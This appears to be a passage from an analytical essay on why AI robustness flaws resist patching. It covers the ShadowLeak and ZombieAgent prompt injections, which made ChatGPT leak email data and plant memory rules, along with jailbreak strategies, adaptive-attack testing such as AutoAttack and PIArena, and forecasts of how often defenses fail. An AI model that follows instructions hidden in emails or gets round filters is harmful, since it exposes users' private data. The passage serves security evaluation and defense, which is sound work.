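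His argument shows that the design of language models doesn't guarantee that they will keep instructions separate from data. Attacks still need not succeed often, because a model can learn the distinction without anyone building it in, and some recent commercial models resist injections much better than older ones. But a developer who relies on this learned distinction has to keep testing it against new attacks, while a parameterised query works the same way for any input.

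SQL injection doesn't fit the bug-fixing expectation perfectly either. Researchers first described it in the 1990s, and by David C's account it peaked around 2010 and became rare only after a decade of break-ins had led to better methods and safer defaults. However, *ChatGPT falls to new data-pilfering attack*, a news article from January 2026, says that SQL injection still helps hackers compromise websites. Both accounts can be partly right, because a reliable repair exists for each vulnerable query but somebody has to apply it.

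### A ChatGPT flaw that returned after a fix

The same article, *ChatGPT falls to new data-pilfering attack*, describes a prompt injection attack that OpenAI blocked but attackers were soon able to use again in a new form. The original, ShadowLeak, affected Deep Research, a ChatGPT feature that can read a user's email while researching a question. An attacker sent the user an email with instructions in tiny or white-on-white text. When Deep Research read the email, it followed the instructions and sent private information from the inbox to the attacker, without the user having to click on anything.

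According to ThaiCERT's *“ShadowLeak” Vulnerability Exposes Gmail Data via ChatGPT Deep Research* (2025), the security company Radware reported the flaw to OpenAI on June 18, 2025, and OpenAI patched it in early August. The attack made ChatGPT add private data to a web address and open it, which sent the data to whoever ran the site. After the fix, ChatGPT would open an address only exactly as it found it.

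In January 2026, Radware (2026) announced a revised attack, ZombieAgent. It gave ChatGPT a complete list of ready-made web addresses, and ChatGPT could leak information through its choice of which ones to open, without changing any of them. eWeek's *A ‘Zombie’ AI Attack Shows How ChatGPT Can Leak Your Secrets* reports that Radware could also make ChatGPT save malicious rules in its long-term memory, so that it would keep leaking data in later conversations without another email from the attacker.

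Radware sells security products, so it has a reason to exaggerate the danger, but the sequence of attacks and fixes is informative however large the danger was. OpenAI's fix stopped the attack Radware had reported by blocking one way of sending data out. ChatGPT still followed instructions in a stranger's email, so the next attack could use the same weakness. The Hacker News reports a similar sequence at Google, which strengthened Gemini against prompt injection and then patched it again after a researcher got around the new defenses. There was no evidence that criminals had used the researcher's technique.

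### Useful features that an attacker can reverse

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that many adversarial examples come from something the network learned correctly. If they are right, these examples don't come from training mistakes that better engineering could remove, so there is less reason to expect that they can be fixed like bugs.

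They call any number that one can compute from an image a feature. Suppose there are two classes, with the label $y$ equal to $+1$ for a cat and $-1$ for a dog. A feature $f$, scaled to average zero over all the images, is useful if

$$\mathbb{E}\big[y\cdot f(x)\big]>0,$$

which means that it tends to be positive for cats and negative for dogs. It is robust if it remains useful after an attacker has made the worst permitted change $\delta$ to each image:

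$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\delta\in\Delta(x)}y\cdot f(x+\delta)\Big]>0.$$

Suppose a faint texture measures 0.1 on average in pictures of cats and -0.1 in pictures of dogs. The first expression is then 0.1, so the texture helps tell them apart. If invisible changes can shift the measurement by 0.3 in either direction, the second expression is $0.1-0.3=-0.2$, and the texture now indicates the wrong animal. The texture is therefore a useful feature but not a robust one, like the faint clues in the earlier example about adversarial training.

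To test whether networks use such features, Ilyas and colleagues altered the training images of CIFAR-10. They picked a wrong class for each image, made small changes until an ordinary network classified the image as that class, and then gave it the wrong label. A picture that people would still recognize as a dog might now be labeled "cat". They trained a new network on these images alone and tested it on normal photographs with correct labels.

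If the changes had exploited only quirks of the first network, the second would have learned nothing useful about real cats and should have been about 10% accurate, the same as guessing among ten classes.

| Training images | Accuracy on normal CIFAR-10 test images (%) |
|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3 |
| Altered images, with a random class as the label | 63.3 |
| Altered images, with each class always relabeled as the same other class | 43.7 |

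The last row is the most striking. If every dog in training has the label "cat", a network that relies on shapes will call real dogs cats, so a network can classify normal photographs correctly only by using the faint patterns that the attack added. In the random version, a little information about the visible shapes could have leaked into the labels and raised the score. The last row answers that objection, because there the same information would have lowered the score.

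In another experiment, Ilyas and colleagues rebuilt the training images to contain mainly the features used by an adversarially trained network. A network trained on these images in the ordinary way, without adversarial examples, became fairly robust, so its robustness depended on which features were in the data.

If this explanation is right, the training code has no faulty line to fix. It is supposed to make the network use whatever predicts the label, and it does. Removing the fragile features would also reduce accuracy, as adversarial training does. Training a replacement on the same data wouldn't help much either, because it would probably learn many of the same features. Ilyas and colleagues think this overlap is why adversarial examples made for one network often fool another.

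Later research has complicated this account. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) proposed that many fragile features are small parts of meaningful ones, such as a cat's whiskers, instead of patterns that mean nothing to people. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questioned whether fragile features are as useful as natural ones, because if they were, a network should be able to learn good general representations from them alone. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledged that adversarial examples could have other causes and cited some that did not use useful features. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls these "adversarial bugs" and describes them as blind spots of a particular set of weights. The title of the 2019 paper is therefore too neat, but these blind spots also come from training, and there is no line of code to correct.

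The experiment was about images, and no one has shown that the same explanation covers Go or prompt injection, but the resemblance is suggestive. A method of judging whether stones are safe can work in almost every normal game and still fail on large rings. Following written instructions is the main thing people want from a chatbot, and prompt injection uses that ability against them. In both cases, removing the behavior would also remove something useful.

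### Disclosure without a complete patch

If repairs are partial, the usual system for reporting flaws has to change. CSET expects patches for machine learning systems to be slow and imperfect, and to cost money or reduce performance. Some vendors may be unable or unwilling to issue them, which would leave users like people running a version of Windows that Microsoft no longer supports. CSET therefore recommends that reports emphasize ways to limit the damage and that researchers inform users and their security teams as well as the vendor.

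Models that adapt to each user are harder to check. The rules that ZombieAgent planted in ChatGPT's memory belonged to one person's account, so a test of the shared model would not have revealed them. CSET also wants researchers to supply working attacks more often, because it is hard to tell from inspection alone whether a particular model is vulnerable. With ordinary software, a defender can often tell from the version number.

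Researchers commonly give a company 90 or 120 days to fix a flaw before they publish it. In August 2025, Willison reviewed a series of prompt injection flaws in *The Summer of Johann*, all reported in AI products by one security researcher. The vendors had fixed some, but an "alarming number" were still open when the deadline passed. That doesn't prove the flaws were impossible to fix, since companies also neglect ordinary bugs, but it does mean that users sometimes learned of a danger before they had a patch for it.

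### Repairs that do work

A deployed chatbot also contains a lot of ordinary code, which developers can patch as they would any other software. In 2023, an attacker who got an instruction into ChatGPT's input could make it display an image from an outside website and hide private data in the image's address. *OpenAI Begins Tackling ChatGPT Data Leak Vulnerability* (Willison, 2023) reports that OpenAI made the interface check whether an image is safe before loading it. Willison thought the fix a bit odd because it did not simply block all outside images. TechRadar's *A hard truth for the AI era* describes another leak, through the system that looks up website addresses, which OpenAI patched on February 20, 2026.

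Such patches don't stop a model from following hidden instructions, but they can prevent the instructions from doing harm. Similarly, the rule against early passing kept KataGo from passing too soon, even though its network could still rank passing as the best move.

There is also a case for repairing the learned parts, if developers can do it quickly and cover many attacks at once. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) studied how well a developer could react after seeing a few jailbreaks, instead of trying to build a defense that would withstand all of them. They used six jailbreak strategies, including one that hid harmful requests in a code or cipher and another that led the model toward a forbidden topic over several messages.

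For each jailbreak strategy, Peng and colleagues' method starts with one successful example and has a language model write similar ones about other harmful subjects, in up to 1,000 attempts. It then trains a filter on these examples, along with harmless requests so that the filter doesn't learn to block everything. The filter checks each message before it reaches the chatbot. They tested this with three chatbots and measured success on new jailbreaks of the same kinds and on variants the filter had not been trained on.

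The filter cut the attack success rate by a factor of more than 240 on the same kinds of jailbreak and more than 15 on the variants. The average success rate over both groups was 12% without the artificial examples and about 1.3% with the full number of them. The filter blocked only slightly more harmless requests than before. Text-matching rules written by a language model also worked well on familiar jailbreaks but lost much more of their effect on the variants than the filter did.

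One report led to protection against a whole family of attacks, which is better generalization than the bug-fixing expectation requires. It is also better than KataGo's retraining seemed to achieve, but the tests were different. Peng and colleagues chose their variants in advance. For the cipher strategy, the filter learned from requests in a Caesar cipher or in ASCII codes and was then tested on requests in Morse code. These were static attacks, because no attacker studied the new filter and searched for a way past it. KataGo also did very well against static attacks after each round of training, and its weaknesses appeared when someone trained a new attack against the updated version. Peng and colleagues say that attackers who learn how the response system works may be able to exploit it, and that this needs more research.

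Rapid response can still work after attackers get past the filter, however, because the developer can update it again. Its success then depends on how much harm attackers do before each update. The developer has to notice the successful jailbreaks, and Peng and colleagues assumed that a later review of the chatbot's answers would find them. Their approach suits misuse that takes many conversations, or in which each answer does little damage. If a single answer could cause a disaster, an update afterwards would come too late.

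### Why only one of the habits carried over

The adaptive-adversary assumption applies to any kind of defense, because the max-min inequality holds for any table of defenses and attacks, whether the entries describe ciphers, spam filters or Go programs. The assumption requires only that the attacker can choose after the defender has committed. Neural networks meet that condition at least as well as older systems do, because a network usually stays fixed after release while attackers can query it as often as their budget allows.

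The expectation that flaws can be fixed one by one depends on how people build software. Programmers divide a program into parts with separate purposes so that they can understand and change one part without disturbing the rest. Neural network training isn't designed to produce such parts. It adjusts millions or billions of parameters together until the network does well on its examples. A developer who wants to correct one behavior usually has to train the network again on more examples, and can find out only by testing how far it generalizes the correction.

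The exceptions follow the same division. KataGo's passing rule and parameterised queries lasted because people had written the part that needed changing and could specify what it should do for every input. OpenAI's restriction on web addresses was also a precise rule, but it prohibited changing an address, while the danger was sending out private data by any means. Precise fixes to ordinary software can also address the wrong problem.

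Under the bug-fixing expectation, a developer reruns the reported attack after a repair and considers the flaw fixed if the attack fails. KataGo would have passed that test after nearly every round of retraining. Under the adaptive-adversary assumption, the repaired system is a new defense, and someone has to design a new attack against it.

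## How the assumption entered the rules for testing robustness

Machine learning researchers took about three years to make adaptive testing normal. Tramèr and colleagues put the share of new defenses tested with adaptive attacks at close to zero in 2017, one third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. The first two figures come from the studies of only ten detectors and nine conference defenses, so the one third is three defenses. The 2020 figure is a little high, given the gaps in the papers they examined that year. Designers also became more willing to share code. Seven of the ten detectors from 2017 had no public code, while code for all thirteen defenses examined in 2020 was either public or supplied on request.

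Tramèr and colleagues credit part of the change to written guidelines. The set that Carlini and colleagues published in February 2019 became the starting point for most of what followed. Its nine authors included people who had broken defenses and people who had built them. Carlini and Athalye had broken many, Papernot had invented defensive distillation, and Mądry and Tsipras had helped develop adversarial training.

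### Permitted secrets and the unaware attacker

The guidelines follow Kerckhoffs's principle but permit a small secret that is easy to replace and impossible to extract through queries. Fresh random choices for each input meet both conditions, as long as the attacker knows their probabilities. A fixed random vector that the defender adds to every output does not, because queries can reveal it. Suppose an attacker has a copy of the network and knows that it gives a certain picture a score of 4.0 for "cat". If the defended system returns 4.7, the attacker learns that the secret number for "cat" is 0.7 and can subtract it from every later "cat" score.

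Carlini and colleagues also rejected any threat model in which the attacker is unaware of the defense. Carlini and Wagner had included such an attacker in their 2017 study of detectors, but only to show that some detectors failed even against an opponent that weak. They later regretted not making this clear and discouraged researchers from citing the study to justify testing against such an attacker.

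Some researchers study robustness for reasons other than security. They may want to know how badly a self-driving car could fail in rare conditions, or how far networks still are from human vision. Carlini and colleagues argue that these questions also concern the worst input that exists, not the worst one that a standard attack finds. Whatever their reason for studying robustness, researchers therefore need to imagine an attacker who will take as long as necessary to develop the best attack.

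### The checklist

Most of the guidelines consist of a checklist of mistakes that had spoiled earlier tests. These are some of its practical checks.

| Check | Mistake it can reveal |
|---|---|
| Attack the complete defense, from input to output | The designer attacked only one part of it |
| Double the number of steps and see whether the attack succeeds more often | The attack stopped too early |
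| Remove the protective parts and run the attack again | The attack fails for a reason unrelated to the defense |
| Hold a defense's random choices fixed | The attack fails even without the randomness |
| Try a new attack on a defense that others have already broken | The new attack doesn't work on anything |
| Try at least 10,000 random changes to each image | A gradient attack is missing easy adversarial examples |
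| Test with attacks that the defender did not use in training | The network has learned to resist only one attack |

Some of these checks would have caught later failures. Ensemble diversity, one of the thirteen defenses of 2020, was tested with attacks that stopped long before accuracy stopped falling. Carlini and colleagues say few realistic attackers could compute 100 attack steps but not 1,000.

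Other checks need only arithmetic. If pixel values run from 0 to 1 and the attacker may change each by up to 0.5, the attacker can turn any picture solid gray. No classifier can then do better than guessing, so a higher reported accuracy means the attack has missed changes that would fool the classifier.

The checklist also covers how researchers report results. If a defense claimed 99% accuracy and a later attack reduced it to 80%, anyone comparing a new defense with it should use 80%. Designers should release their code and the trained network, because rebuilding a defense from a paper is slow and unreliable. Athalye and colleagues had spent five times as long rebuilding the 2018 defenses as attacking them, and still got one wrong.

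The first item on the list is a warning not to follow the list mindlessly. Carlini and colleagues wrote that a useless defense could probably pass every check, and that some of the strongest known defenses, including adversarial training, didn't satisfy all of them. They also thought independent tests would remain valuable even if every designer followed the advice. By their count, researchers were publishing ten papers that proposed defenses for every paper that re-examined old defenses.

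### Counting the best attack on each input

The checklist repeats the rule that Athalye and colleagues recommended in 2018, which is to count an image as correctly classified only if the model classifies it correctly under every attack. In the extreme case, two attacks each fool the model on a different five of ten images, so each alone gives a robust accuracy of 50%, but the true figure is 0%. The rule also prevents a common confusion, in which one defense looks better against attack A and another against attack B. An attacker would use whichever attack worked, so neither comparison shows which defense is more robust.

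Carlini and colleagues concede that the best single attack often gives nearly the same figure as the combination. Results from a standard set of attacks soon showed that this depends on the network.

### AutoAttack

Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, observed that even papers that tried to follow the guidelines could test their defenses badly. They thought this happened because every attack needed tuning by hand for every new defense, so they introduced AutoAttack, a set of four attacks with all settings fixed in advance.

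Two of the four attacks in AutoAttack are improved versions of projected gradient descent (PGD). Ordinary PGD takes steps of a fixed size, and its results depend heavily on that size. The improved versions start with steps twice as large as the allowed change, so that they can cross the whole permitted region. At certain checkpoints, they halve the step size and return to the best image found so far if fewer than three quarters of the recent steps raised the loss or if the best result has stopped improving.

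One version uses cross-entropy, the standard training loss, and the other uses a new loss that Croce and Hein designed. In its basic form, for an image of class $y$ with logits $z$, it is

$$\mathrm{DLR}(x,y)=-\frac{z_y-\max_{i\ne y}z_i}{z_{\pi_1}-z_{\pi_3}},$$

where $z_{\pi_1}$ and $z_{\pi_3}$ are the largest and third-largest logits. The loss is positive only when the classifier is wrong. Suppose the logits are 5, 3 and 1, and the first class is correct. The loss is then $-(5-3)/(5-1)=-0.5$. If a network multiplies all its logits by 100, its answers stay the same and so does this loss, because $-(500-300)/(500-100)$ is also $-0.5$. Cross-entropy behaves very differently. With logits of 500, 300 and 100, the wrong classes have probabilities so close to zero that ordinary computer arithmetic rounds the gradient to zero, the same effect that had protected defensive distillation.

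The third attack, FAB, looks for the smallest change that causes an error. The fourth, Square Attack, is a black-box attack that tries random changes and uses no gradients. The table gives the robust accuracy of four CIFAR-10 networks under each attack and under all four together, where a network gets credit for an image only if every attack on it fails. The attacker could change each pixel by up to about 8 steps out of 255.

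| Network | Reported by its designers (%) | PGD, cross-entropy (%) | PGD, new loss (%) | FAB (%) | Square Attack (%) | All four (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carmon and colleagues | 62.5 | 61.74 | 59.54 | 60.12 | 66.63 | 59.53 |
| Atzmon and colleagues | 43.17 | 79.67 | 41.16 | 40.73 | 47.99 | 40.22 |
| Wang and Zhang | 66.9 | 69.62 | 29.73 | 29.10 | 66.77 | 26.93 |
| k-Winners-Take-All | 52.4 | 39.99 | 32.34 | 79.28 | 20.44 | 18.50 |

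On the first network, combining the attacks is barely more effective than using the best single one. On the others, it lowers accuracy by a further half a percentage point to about two points. The larger benefit is protection against choosing the wrong attack. A designer who relied on cross-entropy would have measured 79.67% accuracy for Atzmon and colleagues' network, almost double its accuracy under the combination.

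Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 networks without random components and, for 48 of them, found lower accuracy than the designers had reported. The difference was more than 10 percentage points in 13 cases and more than 30 in 8. For the other network, AutoAttack came within 0.03 points of the reported figure, which the designers had obtained with an attack that used much more computation and started from 180 different points. AutoAttack also found lower accuracy than reported for all nine randomized networks, for which Croce and Hein changed the attacks to average over the random choices.

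Croce and Hein had not designed AutoAttack for any of these defenses. Much of the overestimation therefore came from weak or badly tuned attacks, and a competent general-purpose attack could correct it without knowledge of the particular defense. This qualifies the adaptive-adversary assumption, but AutoAttack is still not sufficient on its own. Tailored attacks had done better on some of the 2020 defenses, and Croce and Hein themselves recommended AutoAttack as a "minimal test" for new ones.

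### A leaderboard for attacks that should be tailored

A fixed test makes scores comparable across defenses, but an adaptive test has to differ from one defense to the next. This became a pressing problem when *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) set up a public leaderboard based on AutoAttack. An earlier site, RobustML, had relied entirely on attacks submitted by other researchers. These were the right kind of test, but few people sent any in, so the site did not fully show which defenses worked.

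To deal with the problem, Croce and colleagues first limited which networks could enter their benchmark. A network must in general have nonzero gradients, always give the same answer for the same input, and not run an optimization search while classifying. They chose these rules because standard attacks often fail on networks that break them, even when those networks are no more robust. The rules would exclude most of the nine conference defenses from 2018, including thermometer encoding, random resizing and Defense-GAN.

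The restrictions also exclude randomized smoothing, one of the two defenses that withstood attack, because it depends on random noise. Croce and colleagues acknowledge that randomness can be useful and that their restrictions may bias the leaderboard, but they preferred reliable scores to a list open to every defense. The top entries were all variants of adversarial training. This is good evidence that adversarial training beats the other methods admitted, but we can conclude little from it about the methods excluded.

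RobustBench's maintainers test each network themselves with AutoAttack, under the same limits. Designers must publish a paper and provide the trained network. An entry without the network can appear temporarily, marked as unverified. Anyone may submit a better attack, and a separate column shows the lowest accuracy found by any method.

AutoAttack also raises a warning when Square Attack lowers accuracy by more than 0.2 percentage points below what the gradient attacks achieved. A black-box attack that finds much more than white-box ones was among the warning signs of 2018. Croce and colleagues added this check after testing k-Winners-Take-All, the defense designed to make gradients useless. Its designers had claimed 52.4%, and AutoAttack found 18.50%. When they ran Square Attack from 30 random starts instead of one, accuracy fell to 7.40%. Tramèr and colleagues' tailored attack brought it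 down to 0.16%. (The networks may not have been identical, since Tramèr and colleagues give the original claim as 50.0%.)

AutoAttack removed most of the false robustness, the warning correctly indicated that some was left, and finding the rest required people to examine how the defense worked. A high score from a fixed test becomes even harder to interpret once designers know which four attacks they will face. Croce and colleagues invited adaptive attacks partly to keep designers from adapting to AutoAttack. MeanSparse's apparent gain over the leading network disappeared under an adaptive attack, which shows that a fixed test can make a new method look better than it is.

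Attacks can also fit particular defenses too closely. Researchers had often compared new attacks on the same two well-known networks for each dataset, and on one of these networks the best attack beat the second best by only 0.03 percentage points. RobustBench made more than 80 networks available partly so that researchers would test new attacks on many of them.

AutoAttack remains common. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) cites the 2019 checklist, including its call for adaptive attacks, and then measures robustness with AutoAttack on 1,024 images. That is a sensible choice for a paper about privacy, which needs only a consistent way to compare networks. The same measurement would be weaker evidence that a new defense against adversarial examples works.

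### Standard tests for prompt injection

By 2026, language-model researchers had built many benchmarks, but these mostly encouraged the static testing that had made many defenses of 2025 look strong. In *PIArena*, Geng, Yin and colleagues (2026) compared eight earlier prompt-injection benchmarks. All eight used static attacks, and only three also tested defenses. PIArena is their attempt at a common platform, and unlike the others it includes an attack that adapts to the defense.

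The attack begins with an instruction that the attacker wants the target model to follow, such as recommending a product. An attacking language model rewrites the instruction using ten strategies, such as presenting it as an author's note or a system update. If none of these versions works, the attacking model revises them. It makes the instruction less conspicuous if a defense detected or removed it, and more forceful if the target model ignored it. If the reply doesn't make clear why the attempt failed, the attacking model has to guess.

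This standardizes an adaptive test in a way that AutoAttack did not, by applying the same procedure to every defense to produce different text for each. Geng and colleagues report that the procedure got past many leading defenses, and that commercial models such as GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro were still vulnerable to prompt injection.

The procedure, however, meets only half of the adaptive-adversary assumption. The attacker moves second and learns from the replies, but doesn't read a description of the defense to find its weak point. Knowing how the defense worked had made a clear difference in the tests of MELON. Geng and colleagues also used a small attacking model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct. Weak attackers had made Gemini 4 Argon look almost immune, so a good result on PIArena should count for less than a bad one.

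### How many tries the attacker gets

An image classifier without random components gives the same answer each time it sees the same picture, so there is no point in repeating a failed attack. A language model usually chooses its words partly at random, and an injection that fails once may work on the next try. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts is

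$$1-(1-p)^k.$$

An attack that works 5% of the time has a 40% chance of succeeding at least once in 10 attempts and a more than 99% chance in 100. An attack success rate therefore means little without the number of attempts allowed.

In January 2025, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body that tests AI models, addressed this problem in *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*. CAISI uses "agent hijacking" to mean prompt injection against AI agents. According to a summary by the machine learning software company Weights & Biases, repeating the attacks raised their average success rate from 57% to 80%.

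The formula would have predicted a larger increase. If every attack had a 57% chance of success on each try, two tries would succeed 82% of the time, and ten would almost always succeed. A rise to only 80% after multiple tries suggests that some attacks worked nearly every time while others hardly ever did. Repeating an attack helps if it sometimes works, but it doesn't replace searching for a better one, so a test that allows 100 repetitions of an old attack is still static.

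A useful report would state both how many attempts the attacker made and what the attacker could change between them. Otherwise readers cannot separate the effect of learning from the effect of trying again.

### Binding rules, advice and practice

Official bodies have accepted the case for adaptive testing, but they mostly recommend it rather than require it. In March 2025, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) reviewed defenses against adversarial examples in a taxonomy of attacks on machine learning. It cites the studies of 2017, 2018 and 2020 as evidence that stronger attacks had defeated many proposed defenses. It also repeats Tramèr and colleagues' recommendation that designers create adaptive attacks instead of only running well-known ones.

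NIST names adversarial training, randomized smoothing, and formal verification as three approaches that have held up. Formal verification uses mathematics to prove that no permitted change to the input can alter a network's answer, but it is too slow for large networks and cannot handle some of their operations. NIST warns that all three approaches reduce accuracy and require more computation.

NIST's *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025), a taxonomy by Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, is not binding. It is meant to give people a common vocabulary and to inform later standards and practice guides. A company that tested its model only against a list of old attacks would be ignoring good advice, but it would not be breaking a NIST rule.

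The European Union's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, a category meant for the most capable models, to carry out and document adversarial testing. The methods must reflect the state of the art, but the Act does not explicitly require anyone to design attacks for the particular model and its safeguards. A regulator could argue that the state of the art now includes such attacks, but a company that ran a long list of known jailbreaks could also claim to have done adversarial testing.

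The EU's code of practice for these models is voluntary, but companies can use it to show compliance with the Act. Under the code, safeguards should be sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure, such as jailbreaking. This standard comes closer to the adaptive-adversary assumption, because safeguards that stop only old jailbreaks are not robust in any useful sense. People could still disagree about how skilled the attacker should be and how long the attack should last.

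Some developers do more than these rules clearly require. Google DeepMind's researchers attacked the company's newest model with a team of cooperating agents and published the success rates. OpenAI let CAISI test ChatGPT Agent, which carries out tasks for users, under a voluntary agreement. OpenAI reports that CAISI combined ordinary software vulnerabilities with an agent hijacking attack and got past several of the product's AI-based protections. The full attack worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the problems within one business day of hearing about them.

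CAISI's test was more fully adaptive than any leaderboard can be. Its staff looked for a way through the whole product, including the ordinary code around the model, and used ChatGPT Agent itself to help find the weaknesses. A benchmark of hidden instructions would have covered only one part of that attack. But such a thorough test requires skilled people and the developer's cooperation, which OpenAI gave voluntarily. CAISI has continued to work on agent hijacking, and a year after its first article it wrote that models from the Chinese company DeepSeek remained more vulnerable than leading American ones.

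## What the cases have in common, and how often the assumption was right

In five studies published between 2017 and 2025, researchers retested 52 defenses with attacks meant to beat them and broke 50. Laplace's rule, a simple formula for predicting the next case from past ones, gives a 94% chance that the next defense will also fail. This estimate is probably too high, because the researchers chose most of their targets by hand. Using only the two studies that covered every defense meeting a stated criterion gives 86%.

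### The count

| Year | Study | Tested | Broken | How the researchers chose the defenses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Carlini and Wagner | 10 | 10 | All detectors in the first seven papers to propose any |
| 2018 | Athalye and colleagues | 9 | 7 | All papers at one conference that claimed white-box robustness without a proof |
| 2020 | Tramèr and colleagues | 13 | 13 | By hand from three conferences, one for each idea |
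| 2025 | Zhan and colleagues | 8 | 8 | By hand, as a "representative and practical subset" |
| 2025 | *The Attacker Moves Second* | 12 | 12 | By hand, to cover a wide range of techniques |

"Broken" here means that an attack did much better than the designers had reported, which is what the adaptive-adversary assumption predicts. A broken defense is not always useless.

The two studies from 2025 both tested the Protect AI detector and Prompt Sandwiching. Counting each of these defenses once leaves 48 broken out of 50. The delimiters that Zhan and colleagues put around untrusted text are also close to Spotlighting, and counting the two as one defense leaves 47 out of 49. The forecast is 94% in every case, so the figures below use the original 52.

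### From the count to a forecast

Suppose each new defense fails with the same unknown probability $p$, and that before seeing any results we consider every value of $p$ from 0 to 1 equally likely. After $s$ failures in $n$ tests, each value of $p$ gets a weight proportional to $p^s(1-p)^{n-s}$, the chance of that record if $p$ were the true rate. The probability that the next defense fails is the weighted average of $p$:

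$$\frac{\int_0^1 p\cdot p^{s}(1-p)^{n-s}\,dp}{\int_0^1 p^{s}(1-p)^{n-s}\,dp}=\frac{s+1}{n+2}.$$

This is the same as adding one imaginary failure and one imaginary survival to the record. The last column below gives the range that contains $p$ with 90% probability under the same assumptions.

| Cases counted | Broken | Forecast for the next defense | 90% range for $p$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five studies | 50 of 52 | 51/54, or 94% | 89% to 98% |
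| 2017 and 2018 | 17 of 19 | 18/21, or 86% | 72% to 96% |
| 2018 alone | 7 of 9 | 8/11, or 73% | 49% to 91% |

The forecasts differ mainly because both surviving defenses come from 2018, and the other studies add only failures. The imaginary cases also have a larger effect on a small sample. They lower the 2018 figure from 78% to 73%, but the figure for all five studies only from 96% to 94%.

The rule also wrongly treats the defenses as independent draws from one population, so the true ranges are wider than the table suggests. All seven failures in 2018 had spoiled gradients, and two search methods produced all twelve breaks in *The Attacker Moves Second*. The ten detectors of 2017 came from seven papers. If each paper from 2017 and 2018 counts as one case, 14 of 16 failed and the forecast is 83%.

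### Certified defenses and partial breaks

Athalye and colleagues left out two defenses from the same conference because they came with proofs, and a third because it claimed only black-box security. If the proofs are correct, the two certified defenses would have kept whatever accuracy they guaranteed, so one can add them as survivors. (The outcome for the third is anyone's guess.)

One can also refuse to count partial breaks. A reasonable list has six:

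- the dropout detector from 2017, the only one of the ten that Carlini and Wagner did not consider completely broken
- Defense-GAN from 2018
- Mixup inference, ME-Net and asymmetrical adversarial training from 2020
- PIGuard from 2025, which the search got past 71% of the time

| Change to the count | All five studies | 2017 and 2018 | 2018 alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94% | 86% | 73% |
| Two certified defenses added as survivors | 91% | 78% | 62% |
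| Partial breaks not counted | 83% | 76% | 64% |
| Both changes | 80% | 70% | 54% |

Not counting partial breaks favors the defenses. Defense-GAN fell to 3% accuracy a year later, and the three defenses from 2020 owed most of the accuracy they kept to adversarial training. The eight defenses that Zhan and colleagues tested are harder to classify. The attacks succeeded more than half the time, so these could be considered partial breaks. The table counts all eight defenses as broken because plain injections had succeeded only 56% of the time against one undefended agent and 9% against the other.

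Certified defenses should be counted when asking whether any given new defense will fail, but not when asking how far to trust a designer's measurements, because their designers don't rely on measurements alone. For a defense supported only by test results, 86% seems the best starting point. The 2018 figure comes from the cleaner sample, but nine cases are too few to rely on.

### Choosing targets

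Attackers have a reason to pick defenses that look weak, since a successful attack makes a better paper than a failed one. *The Attacker Moves Second* shows how the choice of targets can affect the count, though its targets were chosen for a different reason. The team left out CaMeL and similar defenses, such as Tool Filter and IPIGuard, because the team's attacks would have failed in most of the scenarios. If those three are counted as survivors, the forecast based on that study alone falls from 93% to 76%, and the forecast based on all five studies falls from 94% to 89%.

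Tramèr and colleagues guarded against one form of this bias by publishing a result for every defense they initially selected, though they could still have favored defenses that looked breakable. Peer review biases the sample in the opposite direction. The defenses from 2018 and 2020 had all been accepted at leading conferences, so they were probably better than the average proposal, and researchers may never have tried to attack weaker ones.

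### Attacks that failed

A failed attack is hard to publish because it is hard to interpret. Athalye and colleagues point out that one successful attack shows a defense can be bypassed, while a defender has to show that no attack can succeed. *RAISED*, one of the language-model defenses of 2026, left unsuccessful adaptive runs out of its results for this reason. That was honest, but if everyone does the same, the published record will contain mostly successful attacks.

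We don't know how many failed attacks went unpublished. Fourteen more defenses that withstood serious attacks would lower the forecast based on all five studies to 75%, and 48 would lower it to 50%. Fourteen seems plausible over eight years. The 2018 study is less exposed to this problem because its targets came from a conference program and the paper reports the two attacks that failed.

### The same attackers

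Nicholas Carlini worked on four of the five studies, which account for 44 of the 52 defenses. David Wagner and Florian Tramèr each worked on two of those four. Only Zhan and colleagues share no members with the other teams. They broke all eight of their targets, which gives a forecast of 90%, so the pattern doesn't depend entirely on one group. But they also chose their targets by hand, and they attacked small models to which they had white-box access.

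The forecast therefore describes what happens when unusually skilled people attack a defense. A less skilled team would break fewer defenses, so the forecast is biased as a guide to how defenses fare against typical attackers. But the assumption is about the best attack the threat model allows, and even the skilled teams may have missed that attack.

### Defenses that a retest confirmed

The five studies confirmed only the claims for adversarial training and its cascade version, and the claim for the cascade version was very modest.

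Croce and Hein's tests with AutoAttack provide a larger comparison. Of the 49 networks without random components, 48 scored lower than reported, so by Laplace's rule the next such network has a 96% chance of doing the same. But only 13 fell by more than ten percentage points, so the chance of a fall that large is 27%.

These networks were a different population, and they included adversarially trained networks that lost little accuracy. AutoAttack also wasn't tailored to any of them, so better attacks might have caused more large drops. The comparison still suggests that the assumption predicts the direction of the error much more reliably than its size.

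### Why the defenses failed

The same mistakes recur with images and with text, though in different proportions.

| What went wrong | Image defenses | Language-model defenses |
|---|---|---|
| The designers tested only with attacks that ignored the defense | Defensive distillation, blurring | Spotlighting, MetaSecAlign |
| The designers wrote an adaptive attack, but it was weak | Thermometer encoding, *The Odds are Odd* | Data Sentinel |
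| The attack had no useful gradient to follow | PixelDefend, k-Winners-Take-All | None of the twelve in October 2025 |
| The designers trained the defense on weak or saved attacks | k-Winners-Take-All with adversarial training | StruQ, Circuit Breakers |
| The guard was another network that an attacker could fool | The detectors by Gong and Metzen | Protect AI, PIGuard |

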